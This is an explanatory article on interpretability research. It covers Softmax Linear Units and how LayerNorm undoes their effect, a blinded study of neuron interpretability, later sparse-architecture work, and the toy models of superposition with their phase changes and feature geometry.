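For the vector (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 114.6. Dividing each by the sum gives gates of 0.476 for the two large entries and 0.024 for the two small ones. The first three vectors below are examples from Elhage and colleagues, who round them to whole numbers or simple fractions.

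| Input | SoLU output | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 5.83 | 2.69 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.79 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, and a rotation turns one into the other. SoLU keeps 95% of the length of the first, which lies on an axis, and 25% of the length of the second. A feature on a single neuron therefore passes through the layer much more strongly than the same feature spread over several, which favors putting features on single neurons during training.

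Elhage and colleagues expected three properties of SoLU to help. The first is lateral inhibition, a neuroscience term for active neurons suppressing their neighbours. The second is approximate sparsity, meaning that most outputs are near zero. The third is superlinearity, meaning that a neuron's output grows faster than its input. For example, when other neurons dominate the softmax denominator, raising a neuron's input from 1 to 2 multiplies its output by about 5.4.

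### The cost of SoLU and the LayerNorm that removed it

In early experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues found that adding a LayerNorm immediately after the SoLU removed this loss. They used the extra LayerNorm in most of their experiments but still interpreted the activations from before it was applied.

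Because LayerNorm divides by the spread of a vector's entries, multiplying every entry by the same positive number doesn't change the result. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A model with x · exp(x) as its activation function would therefore compute the same thing, apart from rounding. The softmax denominator changes only the activation values that researchers look at.

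Because LayerNorm rescales the SoLU activations, a feature that SoLU suppresses can look faint in them and still reach the next layer at full strength, provided nothing stronger is active on the same input. For example, SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), leaving aside its learned weights and biases.

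The suppression lasts if another neuron is more strongly active. Suppose one neuron has an input of 4 and another has an input of 1. Multiplying each input by its exponential gives about 218 and 2.7, so the ratio grows from 4 to 1 to about 80 to 1. LayerNorm can't restore the original ratio, because it rescales the whole vector at once. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, while the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

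*Softmax Linear Units* compares SoLU models trained with the LayerNorm to GeLU models of the same sizes, from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. It uses the known relation between loss and model size to convert each difference in loss into a difference in size. Every SoLU model performed like a GeLU model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the 50-billion-parameter model performed like one 1.01 times its size. In most cases, the losses differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. SoLU models did better on arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with no consistent pattern across the other tests. Training slowed by less than 1%.

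Elhage and colleagues had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, which if anything favoured GeLU. But the GeLU models lacked the extra LayerNorm, which favoured SoLU. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021), in *NormFormer*, had put a LayerNorm in the same place in ordinary transformers and found that it helped. In a 125-million-parameter model with several such additions, perplexity was 15.88 with this LayerNorm and 16.14 without it, a difference of about 0.016 nats. That is slightly more than most of the gaps between the SoLU and GeLU models, so SoLU itself might still perform slightly worse than GeLU without the comparison detecting it.

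### Judging 660 neurons

Three of the researchers judged neurons without knowing which model each came from, to test whether SoLU neurons were easier to understand. They used models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the last with 50 billion parameters. At each size they took 60 random neurons from the GeLU model and 60 from the SoLU model. They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, which brought the total to 660.

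For each neuron, a judge typically saw 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, that contained the tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly. Red shading showed how strongly the neuron fired on each token. After one or two minutes, the judge marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

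In models with up to 40 layers, the judges marked about 35% of the GeLU neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. The gap was similar at all four model sizes. With 60 neurons per model, a 25-percentage-point difference at one size is nearly three standard errors, and four such differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%. This gap is only about one standard error, so the experiment gives little evidence that SoLU helped in the largest model. Elhage and colleagues suggested that larger models might represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in one or two minutes. If that were the whole explanation, the score for GeLU neurons should also have fallen, but it was about the same at 64 layers as at smaller sizes. Elhage and colleagues also allowed that something about very deep models might weaken SoLU's effect.

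The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, which suggests that about half of the improvement at that size came from the LayerNorm. But a sample of 60 is too small to be confident of this, and Elhage and colleagues ran this control at only one size.

The judges also disagreed about the GeLU neurons. One marked about 20% of them as interpretable and the other two about 40%, while all three marked about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. In a discussion after the experiment, the stricter judge seemed less willing to ignore weak activations. SoLU makes weak activations harder to see, so the same mixture of features looks cleaner when activations are displayed as red shading. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 4 for its main feature and 2 for an unrelated one. With GeLU, the second activation is about half as strong as the first,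 whereas with SoLU it is about a fifteenth as strong if the softmax denominator is the same.

Elhage and colleagues listed other weaknesses at the time. A quick look can miss a real pattern or suggest a false one. The judges saw few examples of text that fitted a hypothesis but did not activate the neuron, so a neuron that seemed to detect music might respond to only some kinds of music. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose work they cite, had warned in 2021 that a neuron's top examples can be misleading about what it does.

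In a caveat added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become much less confident in the measure. The strongest activations show only whether a neuron responds to one thing when it fires strongly. The team had hoped that such a neuron would also tend to respond to one thing in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for architectures designed to make strong activations clean. They concluded that the measure was probably a poor guide for building models with monosemantic neurons, which is what they had used it for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from an Anthropic team that included several members of the SoLU project, examined examples from the full range of activations.

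The result that still holds is narrower than the original one. SoLU and the LayerNorm together raised the share of neurons whose strongest activations have an obvious common theme, in models with up to 40 layers.

### What the neurons responded to

Elhage and colleagues also explored SoLU models without systematically comparing them with GeLU models. They say they had previously been unable to find most of the neurons they found in this exploration, particularly those in the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress despite a lot of effort.

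The paper's best-supported example is a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, often found in web addresses. In a one-layer model, a neuron affects only the scores for the next token, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the unembedding matrix gives that effect. This neuron raises the scores of mixed-case fragments typical of base64 and lowers those of common English words. Both its weights and the text that activates it most therefore support the interpretation that it responds to base64.

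In larger models, the neurons seemed to do different jobs at different depths:

- **Early layers** often combine tokens into meaningful units. One neuron fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Three others respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively.
- **Middle layers** respond to more abstract properties. One neuron fires on numbers only when they count people.
- **Late layers** often convert words back into tokens. One neuron fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps to spell out "stragglers".

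"Softmax Linear Units" also reports that a neuron in a small model sometimes corresponds to several in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal text seemed to split into separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. The paper presents all these observations as preliminary and most of the individual interpretations as low-confidence.

### The same neuron before and after LayerNorm

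If LayerNorm restores features that SoLU had suppressed, a neuron that looks clean before the LayerNorm should look more mixed after it. To check this, Elhage and colleagues collected examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. For neurons that seemed interpretable, they had the strong impression that more examples failed to fit the interpretation after the LayerNorm, especially at low activations.

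One of them then took a closer look at a single neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted around a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm. He knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, and Elhage and colleagues described the study as informal and possibly biased, though they thought the effect was too striking to be imaginary.

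The algebra gives a reason to expect an effect like this. When every SoLU activation on an input is small, LayerNorm scales them all up, so examples with activations close to zero move into the range the researcher examines. The study confirms that the unrelated activity is there, but it doesn't show that later layers use it. Testing that would require removing the activity and seeing whether the model's predictions get worse.

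Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues tried something close to this at a weekend-style research event. Their report, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023), used a one-layer SoLU model. They took the weakest 10% of activations before the LayerNorm, removed the corresponding values after it and measured the change in loss. If some weak activations were important, they should have stood out, but none did. The team also looked for positions where the MLP layer mattered a lot even though no single neuron was especially active, and found that LayerNorm did not amplify these more than others.

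They reported no compelling evidence for the hypothesis and left the question open. The test was quick, and they warned that they had not checked their results carefully. The test was also poorly suited to detecting a feature spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, because removing any one of the feature's small contributions would barely change the loss.

### Did SoLU hurt performance by preventing superposition?

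SoLU discourages superposition, and using it alone made the models perform worse. Adding the LayerNorm, which allows superposition again, restored their performance. Elhage and colleagues inferred that the models had been relying on superposition, and called this the first real evidence for the hypothesis, though circumstantial.

The inference assumes that SoLU harmed the model by discouraging superposition, but it could have done so in at least two other ways. One is that SoLU makes activations very small. The examples above have four neurons, but real layers have thousands. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), a method for describing neurons automatically, used a SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. In such a layer, if one neuron has an input of 4 and the rest are at 0, SoLU reduces the 4 to about 0.07, while GeLU leaves it almost unchanged. Larger weights in the next matrix could make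 up for this, but the model would have to learn them, and training might go badly in the meantime. Elhage and colleagues originally added the LayerNorm to fix this kind of problem, and only later came to believe that it also let superposition back in.

The *NormFormer* results show that a LayerNorm in this position can help for reasons unrelated to SoLU. Shleifer and colleagues attributed the benefit to their additions evening out the gradients, which in their ordinary transformers were much larger in early layers than in late ones. But the benefit of about 0.016 nats is too small to explain the SoLU models' recovery. Elhage and colleagues equate 5% of model size with about 0.01 nats, so a model that performs as if it were 30 to 50% smaller has lost something like 0.07 to 0.14 nats. Scale could explain a loss of that size only if it hurts SoLU much more than GeLU. The arithmetic for 3,072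 neurons makes that plausible, but nobody has measured it.

SoLU could also hurt performance in a network without superposition, where every feature has its own neuron, because neurons interfere with each other when several features are active together. In a layer of four neurons, if one has an input of 4 and the others have inputs of 0, its output is 3.79. If a second neuron's input also rises to 4, the first neuron's output drops to 1.96, even though its feature is just as strong as before. LayerNorm reduces this interference. In a wide layer where only these two neurons matter, adding the second neuron halves the first one's SoLU output but lowers its value after LayerNorm by only about 29%. LayerNorm could therefore restore performance by reducing interference rather than by letting the network represent more features.

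SoLU hurt performance more in larger models, which Elhage and colleagues thought fitted the superposition account. The wider layers of larger models could also explain this, because a softmax over more neurons gives smaller outputs. For their largest models, they split the softmax into blocks of neurons to spread the work over several processors, which would limit this effect but not necessarily remove it.

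Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found a different sign that SoLU restricts what a model can represent. They joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another with a linear map, and trained only that map. The models had three or four layers and about 9 or 13 million parameters. Feeding SoLU layers into GeLU layers raised the loss more than the reverse at every join point. This was not because SoLU layers are harder to connect in general, since joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GeLU model to itself.

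Brown and colleagues conjectured that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. This could mean that the layers can represent fewer features overall, as the superposition account implies, or that fewer features can be active at once.

To separate the explanations, one could replace the LayerNorm with a fixed multiplier for each layer, large enough to bring SoLU's outputs up to the usual size of GeLU's. This would correct the scale without boosting faint patterns on particular inputs. If performance recovered, scale was the problem, and if it didn't, the result would support the superposition account, though interference between neurons would remain possible.

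Mixed neurons also don't by themselves imply superposition, and Elhage and colleagues could not count the features in their language models. The recovery in performance is what one would expect if the models depend on superposition, but it is weaker evidence than they claimed when they called it "moderate".

### What became of the approach

*Neuron to Graph* used a SoLU model because its neurons were supposed to be easier to describe. Several small projects chose SoLU models trained by Neel Nanda, one of the SoLU researchers, for the same reason. But SoLU did not become a standard part of language models, and Anthropic's interpretability team stopped using it. The one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in October 2023 used an ordinary ReLU. After training the transformer, they decomposed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild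 each activation vector from a small number of learned directions.

By then they thought architecture alone could not make language models fully monosemantic. They had trained models with the most extreme sparsity possible, where only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because the model cannot use combinations of neurons as directions, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

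Bricken and colleagues explained the result with a small example. Suppose four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together, and each determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training on prediction error favours the mixed neuron.

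This weakens the link between superposition and polysemantic neurons, which had been the main reason to suspect superposition. But the example has fewer neurons than features. If the model had a neuron for each of the four features, clean neurons would bring the loss to zero. A designer might therefore still get clean neurons by giving a model far more of them, if the compute needed to run them could be kept low.

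Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, proposes an MLP replacement with very many neurons, of which only a few are active. A separate gating network scores all the neurons and selects eight. Each selected neuron i computes a dot product between its incoming weights and the layer's input z, and the layer adds up the results:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ · w_outᵢ · (w_inᵢ · z)

Here gᵢ is the neuron's score, and the sum includes only the selected neurons. The full layer adds several such groups. To reduce the computation needed for selection, the gating network arranges the neurons in a grid and scores the rows and columns separately, so choosing among a million neurons takes 2,000 scores. Schug's largest models used less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers for each token.

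The neurons have no activation function of their own, so the rest of the layer is linear once the gating network has selected neurons. Adding a nonlinearity made the models worse, raising perplexity in 1.2-billion-parameter models from 18.19 to between 20.64 and 21.09. Unselected neurons contribute exactly zero, so they leave no small activations for a later normalisation to amplify.

Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that the new layer gave lower perplexity than ordinary MLP layers for the same amount of computation. Training time may still differ, because current chips are built for dense calculations. Schug argues that earlier architectures designed for interpretability struggled to catch on because they made models worse or harder to scale. SoLU with LayerNorm doesn't quite fit that explanation, because it matched GeLU at 50 billion parameters. Its weakness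 was that the interpretability gain had nearly vanished at that size.

The interpretability evidence for Schug's layer is limited. He trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and compared the sets of neurons it selected for different words. The model selected similar sets for different names, and also for different forms of the verb "to be". Using one noun's selection in a sentence about another noun moderately shifted the model's choice of adjective. These results concern groups of neurons, and Schug did not test whether single neurons are monosemantic.

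In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead made the connections sparse. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily help represent many features. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network, but the main constraint was on the weights.

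They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it, fixing everything else at its average activation. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of ordinary models with the same overall loss. In the quotation-mark task, one neuron detects that a string has opened and another records whether the mark was single or double. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string.

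Gao and colleagues could also use such a description to predict mistakes. One model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause an error, and it did. The judges in the SoLU experiment, by contrast, never had to predict what a model would do. When Gao and colleagues checked the neurons in the quotation-mark circuit against the full range of training text, only some responded to exactly one thing. More complicated tasks still involved concepts spread over several shared neurons.

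These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

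In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe SoLU as an early attempt at this kind of design. They say its main limitation is that suppressed features return through LayerNorm, and they give this as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of a single layer. They treat the effect as more firmly established than the evidence allows. Barez is also listed on the 2023 report of a search for the effect that found no compelling evidence.

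Special architectures may also be less necessary than the SoLU project assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that in ordinary language models, a given behaviour involves as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a model's output. This is a weaker property than the one SoLU was meant to produce, because each of those neurons may also do other things, but it required no change to the model.

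## The first toy model: storing more features than dimensions

The SoLU experiments gave only indirect evidence of superposition, because nobody knew which features the language models represented or how many there were. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage and colleagues used made-up features instead. They generated lists of random numbers, treated each number as a feature, and trained small networks to compress each list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. They could then count the features a network had kept and measure the angles between their directions.

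### The data and the models

Each input is a vector x with n entries, one per feature. Feature i has strength xᵢ, which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The feature's density, p = 1 − S, is the probability that it is active. In most experiments, all features have the same density and are active independently.

Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which weights the error in reconstructing it. Real features differ in importance too. A classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, gains more from a floppy-ear detector than from most others. Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse because most real ones seem to be rare. Few positions in an image contain a dog's head, and few words refer to Martin Luther King. They acknowledged that the even spread of values between 0 and 1 was arbitrary.

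The network has a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. It compresses the input to h = Wx, which has only m entries, and column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. It then multiplies h by the transpose of the same matrix and adds a bias for each feature. Elhage and colleagues compared a version that stops there with one that also applies a ReLU:

Linear model: x′ = WᵀWx + b

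ReLU output model: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions. Before any ReLU, output i is therefore

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. The sum over j is interference, the amount that other active features add to or subtract from this output. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

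Rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the m hidden numbers have no privileged basis. This makes the model an analogue of the residual stream. To study polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues therefore used different models, whose hidden neurons are nonlinear.

"Toy Models of Superposition" began with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model represented the five most important features at right angles and ignored the other 15 at every sparsity level. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. It set the biases of the ignored features to their average values, the best guess without any information about them. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five. It first stored the less important ones in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. At high sparsity, every feature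 overlapped with others. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions followed the same pattern.

With five features in two dimensions, each feature can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. When the features were dense, the two most important ones had arrows at right angles. At 80% sparsity, four features formed two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, all five arrows pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

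### Why the ReLU matters

For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapted an analysis of linear networks by Saxe and colleagues, which gives a loss of roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

They called the left-hand sum feature benefit. It falls to zero when every feature has a direction of length 1. The right-hand sum measures interference, and because it squares the dot products, negative overlaps increase the loss as much as positive ones. Suppose two features with importances 1 and I have to share one dimension. Storing only the first, with W = [1, 0], gives a loss of I. Storing both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], removes that loss but adds interference of 1 + I. Storing the extra feature never lowers the loss, and Elhage and colleagues note that the same holds for any number of features and dimensions.

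Sparsity can't change this because a linear model's squared error depends only on the inputs' means and covariances. Making all the features rarer therefore shrinks every term in that error in proportion.

To see what the ReLU changes, they grouped the inputs by how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. As p approaches zero, L₀ and L₁ dominate. L₀ only penalises positive biases, which produce an output when nothing is there. If the single active feature has strength 1, L₁ becomes

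Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Suppose feature i is active and feature j is not, and their directions have a dot product of −0.8. With no bias, the linear model outputs −0.8 for feature j, when the correct output is 0. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active.

Positive interference adds error to the output, but a negative bias can reduce it. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the interference from the −0.81 overlaps by setting negative outputs to zero. The network could also remove the interference from the 0.31 overlaps, and still output 1 for a feature of strength 1, by lengthening the vectors so that ‖Wᵢ‖² = 1.45 and setting the biases to −0.45. But a feature of strength 0.5 would then come out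 as only 0.28. The trained pentagons had a milder form of this compromise, with slightly negative biases and slightly lengthened vectors.

*Toy Models of Superposition* treats inputs with one active feature as a limiting case. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses only such inputs and derives an exact formula for the average loss. This restriction makes the mathematics much simpler, but it also excludes inputs where two antipodal features are both active, which is when they interfere with each other.

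### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that shows the trade-off has two features and one hidden dimension. Feature 1 has importance 1, feature 2 has importance I ≤ 1, and both have density p.

If the model drops feature 2, it uses W = [1, 0]. It reconstructs feature 1 perfectly. For feature 2 it always outputs the bias, and the best bias is the average value of x₂, which is p/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of x₂. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, and x₂ is such a number with probability p, so its average square is p/3. Subtracting the square of its mean gives a cost of

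I(p/3 − p²/4)

If the model stores both features with W = [1, −1] and no bias, the hidden number is x₁ − x₂. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are exactly right unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². Suppose then that x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. The outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two strengths. The smaller of two such random numbers has an average square of 1/6, and the total cost is

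(1 + I)p²/6

Superposition wins when this is less than the cost of dropping feature 2. Dividing both costs by p and multiplying by 12 gives 2(1 + I)p < 4I − 3Ip, which rearranges to

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For equally important features the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Density p (with I = 1) | Cost of dropping feature 2 | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
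| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.2133 |

Superposition cuts the loss to about a ninth at p = 0.1 but doubles it at p = 0.8. Dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature is active, whereas sharing a dimension causes error only when both features are active, which is much less likely when features are rare. Without the ReLU, W = [1, −1] would have a loss of (1 + I)(p/3 − p²/4) even with the best biases, which is more than the loss from dropping feature 2 at any density.

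Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, made the same comparison in a model with many dimensions. They placed one additional feature opposite a feature that already had its own dimension. The loss from sharing is proportional to the probability that both features are active, whether or not they occur independently. If the two never occur together, sharing adds no loss. If they always occur together, that probability is p, instead of the p² for independent features. For equally important features, the loss from sharing is then p/3, which is more than p/3 − p²/4 however rare the features are.

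### Abrupt changes and a "confused" solution

The formula predicts that as density falls past the threshold, the best weight for feature 2 jumps from 0 to −1. The lowest achievable loss doesn't jump, because both weights give the same loss at the threshold, but its slope does. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, and Elhage and colleagues tested whether trained networks show it.

They varied the importance of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram had the three regions that the formulas predict, in which the network stored only feature 1, only feature 2, or both. It stored only the more important feature when the features were dense, and both when they were sparse enough. If one feature is ten times as important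 as the other, the formula puts the border at a density of 0.16, so unequally important features must be considerably sparser than equally important ones before storing both gives a lower loss.

With three features in two dimensions, there is also a choice of which features share a dimension. The third feature can share with one of the others, or those two can share and leave the third its own dimension. Trained networks again switched between arrangements roughly where the calculated losses crossed.

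The calculation compares only a few fixed sets of weights. Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the expected loss for every possible pair of weights in the two-feature case, leaving out the biases. He modeled each feature as a mixture of a spike at zero and a uniform distribution, and handled each ReLU by integrating only over the region where its input is positive. The best weights were often close to one of the simple solutions but not identical to it, and some shifted smoothly as sparsity changed. McGrath used this to explain why the phase diagram looks blurred near the point where its three regions meet. The threshold may move only slightly. If both weights in the antipodal solution can grow equally, the threshold for equally important features moves from a density of 0.57 to about 0.58.

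McGrath also found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When the features are dense and both are important, the weights can settle near W = [0.71, 0.71], representing both features in the same direction. Each output is then the average of the two strengths, so the network preserves their total but not how much each feature contributed. He called this the "confused feature" regime.

The confused solution's advantage seems to depend on the model having no biases. Averaging the two features gives a loss of (1 + I)/2 × (p/3 − p²/4). If the features are equally important, dropping one and setting its bias to the mean gives the same loss. If their importances differ, dropping the less important one gives a lower loss. Without biases, the output for a dropped feature is always zero, which gives a loss of p/3 for a feature of importance 1. When both importances are 1 and p = 0.8, that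 loss is 0.267, compared with 0.107 for the confused solution. So McGrath's result is more of a correction for a model without biases than for the model in the original diagram.

### Fractions of a dimension

To study larger models, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 hidden dimensions on 400 features of equal importance and density. A feature's direction has length about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

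They expected this number to fall steadily as the features became sparser. Instead, it stayed near 1 for a while and then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. At 1/2, the network stored about 60 of the 400 features in antipodal pairs, one pair per dimension, and ignored the rest.

An average can hide differences between features, so they also defined a dimensionality for each one:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

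Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The denominator measures how much all the features together use the direction of Wᵢ. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1. In an antipodal pair the denominator is 1 + 1, so D = 1/2.

In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature's overlaps with the other four are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Their squares are about 0.095, 0.095, 0.655 and 0.655. Adding these squares to 1 for the feature itself gives 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5. The five features, at 2/5 of a dimension each, total exactly two dimensions.

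In the run with 400 features, the individual values clustered at a handful of fractions, each of which belongs to a particular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions they span | D for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. It is also the solution to the Thomson problem for eight charges, which is the arrangement they settle into when they repel each other on the surface of a sphere. The toy model's feature directions resemble Thomson solutions because of the loss. If all represented features have length 1 and there are no biases, feature benefit is fixed, and the network can lower the loss only by spreading the directions out to reduce positive overlaps.

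Some Thomson solutions didn't give every feature the same fraction of a dimension. Five charges settle into a triangle around the equator with one charge at each pole. In the networks, the three features in the triangle had D = 2/3 and the two at the poles had D = 1/2, rather than all five having an equal share of 3/5, because the triangle and the pair of poles lie at right angles and don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues suggested that networks with 30 dimensions combine small shapes of this kind. Each feature then interferes with only a few others, so interfering features are less likely to be active at the same time.

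"Toy Models of Superposition" reported that the values of D add up to the number of dimensions when the features are efficiently packed, but did not explain why. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained it in a comment using leverage scores, a quantity from numerical linear algebra. A vector's leverage score measures how much it contributes to the space spanned by the set it belongs to. These scores always add up to the number of dimensions in that space, and they roughly equal D when the vectors are evenly spread out.

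The shapes are less stable when features differ. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features in two dimensions, each with a density of 0.05, and then changed the density of one feature. Making it more common widened the gap around it in the pentagon, and making it rarer narrowed the gap. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two antipodal pairs. The losses of the two arrangements crossed at that point, as in the two-feature case. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers had to train several networks and keep the best.

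Features also moved between arrangements in steps during training. A feature's dimensionality stayed level and then jumped, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time. McGrath's calculation shows that even the two-feature model can have two separate minima. If larger models do too, a feature could stay in one minimum for some time before moving to another, which may explain the jumps.

Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who both worked on "Toy Models of Superposition", reported in a later comment that the shapes often look cleaner when more features share the same dimensions and when training lasts longer. The paper itself had described the geometry as possibly "too elegant to be true" and probably partly specific to the toy model.

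### Features that occur together

Assuming that features are independent is convenient but unrealistic, because features such as fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same pictures. Elhage and colleagues tried two extreme forms of dependence. In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all inactive, though their strengths vary separately. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be active at a time.

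With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, the network consistently put the members of each pair at right angles and made features from different pairs share a dimension. With anticorrelated pairs, it put the members of each pair in opposite directions. Both results fit the fact that opposite directions are harmless for features that never occur together and damaging for features that always do. In a larger test, the network stored twenty features, in two correlated sets of ten, in only ten dimensions, yet the features within each set were nearly orthogonal.

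When there were too few dimensions to put correlated features at right angles, the model placed them side by side. Three correlated pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon, with partners next to each other, when the density was below about 0.05. As density rose, the pairs merged one after another, and all three were merged between about 0.25 and 0.5. A merged pair has a single direction for the sum of its two features, so the network no longer represents them separately. At still higher densities, the result matched that of principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues concluded that superposition suits sparse features, principal components suit correlated ones, and features with both properties lead to a mixture of both solutions.

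*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) kept the ReLU output model but replaced the random features with words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, so the correlations between features came from real text and the true features were still known.

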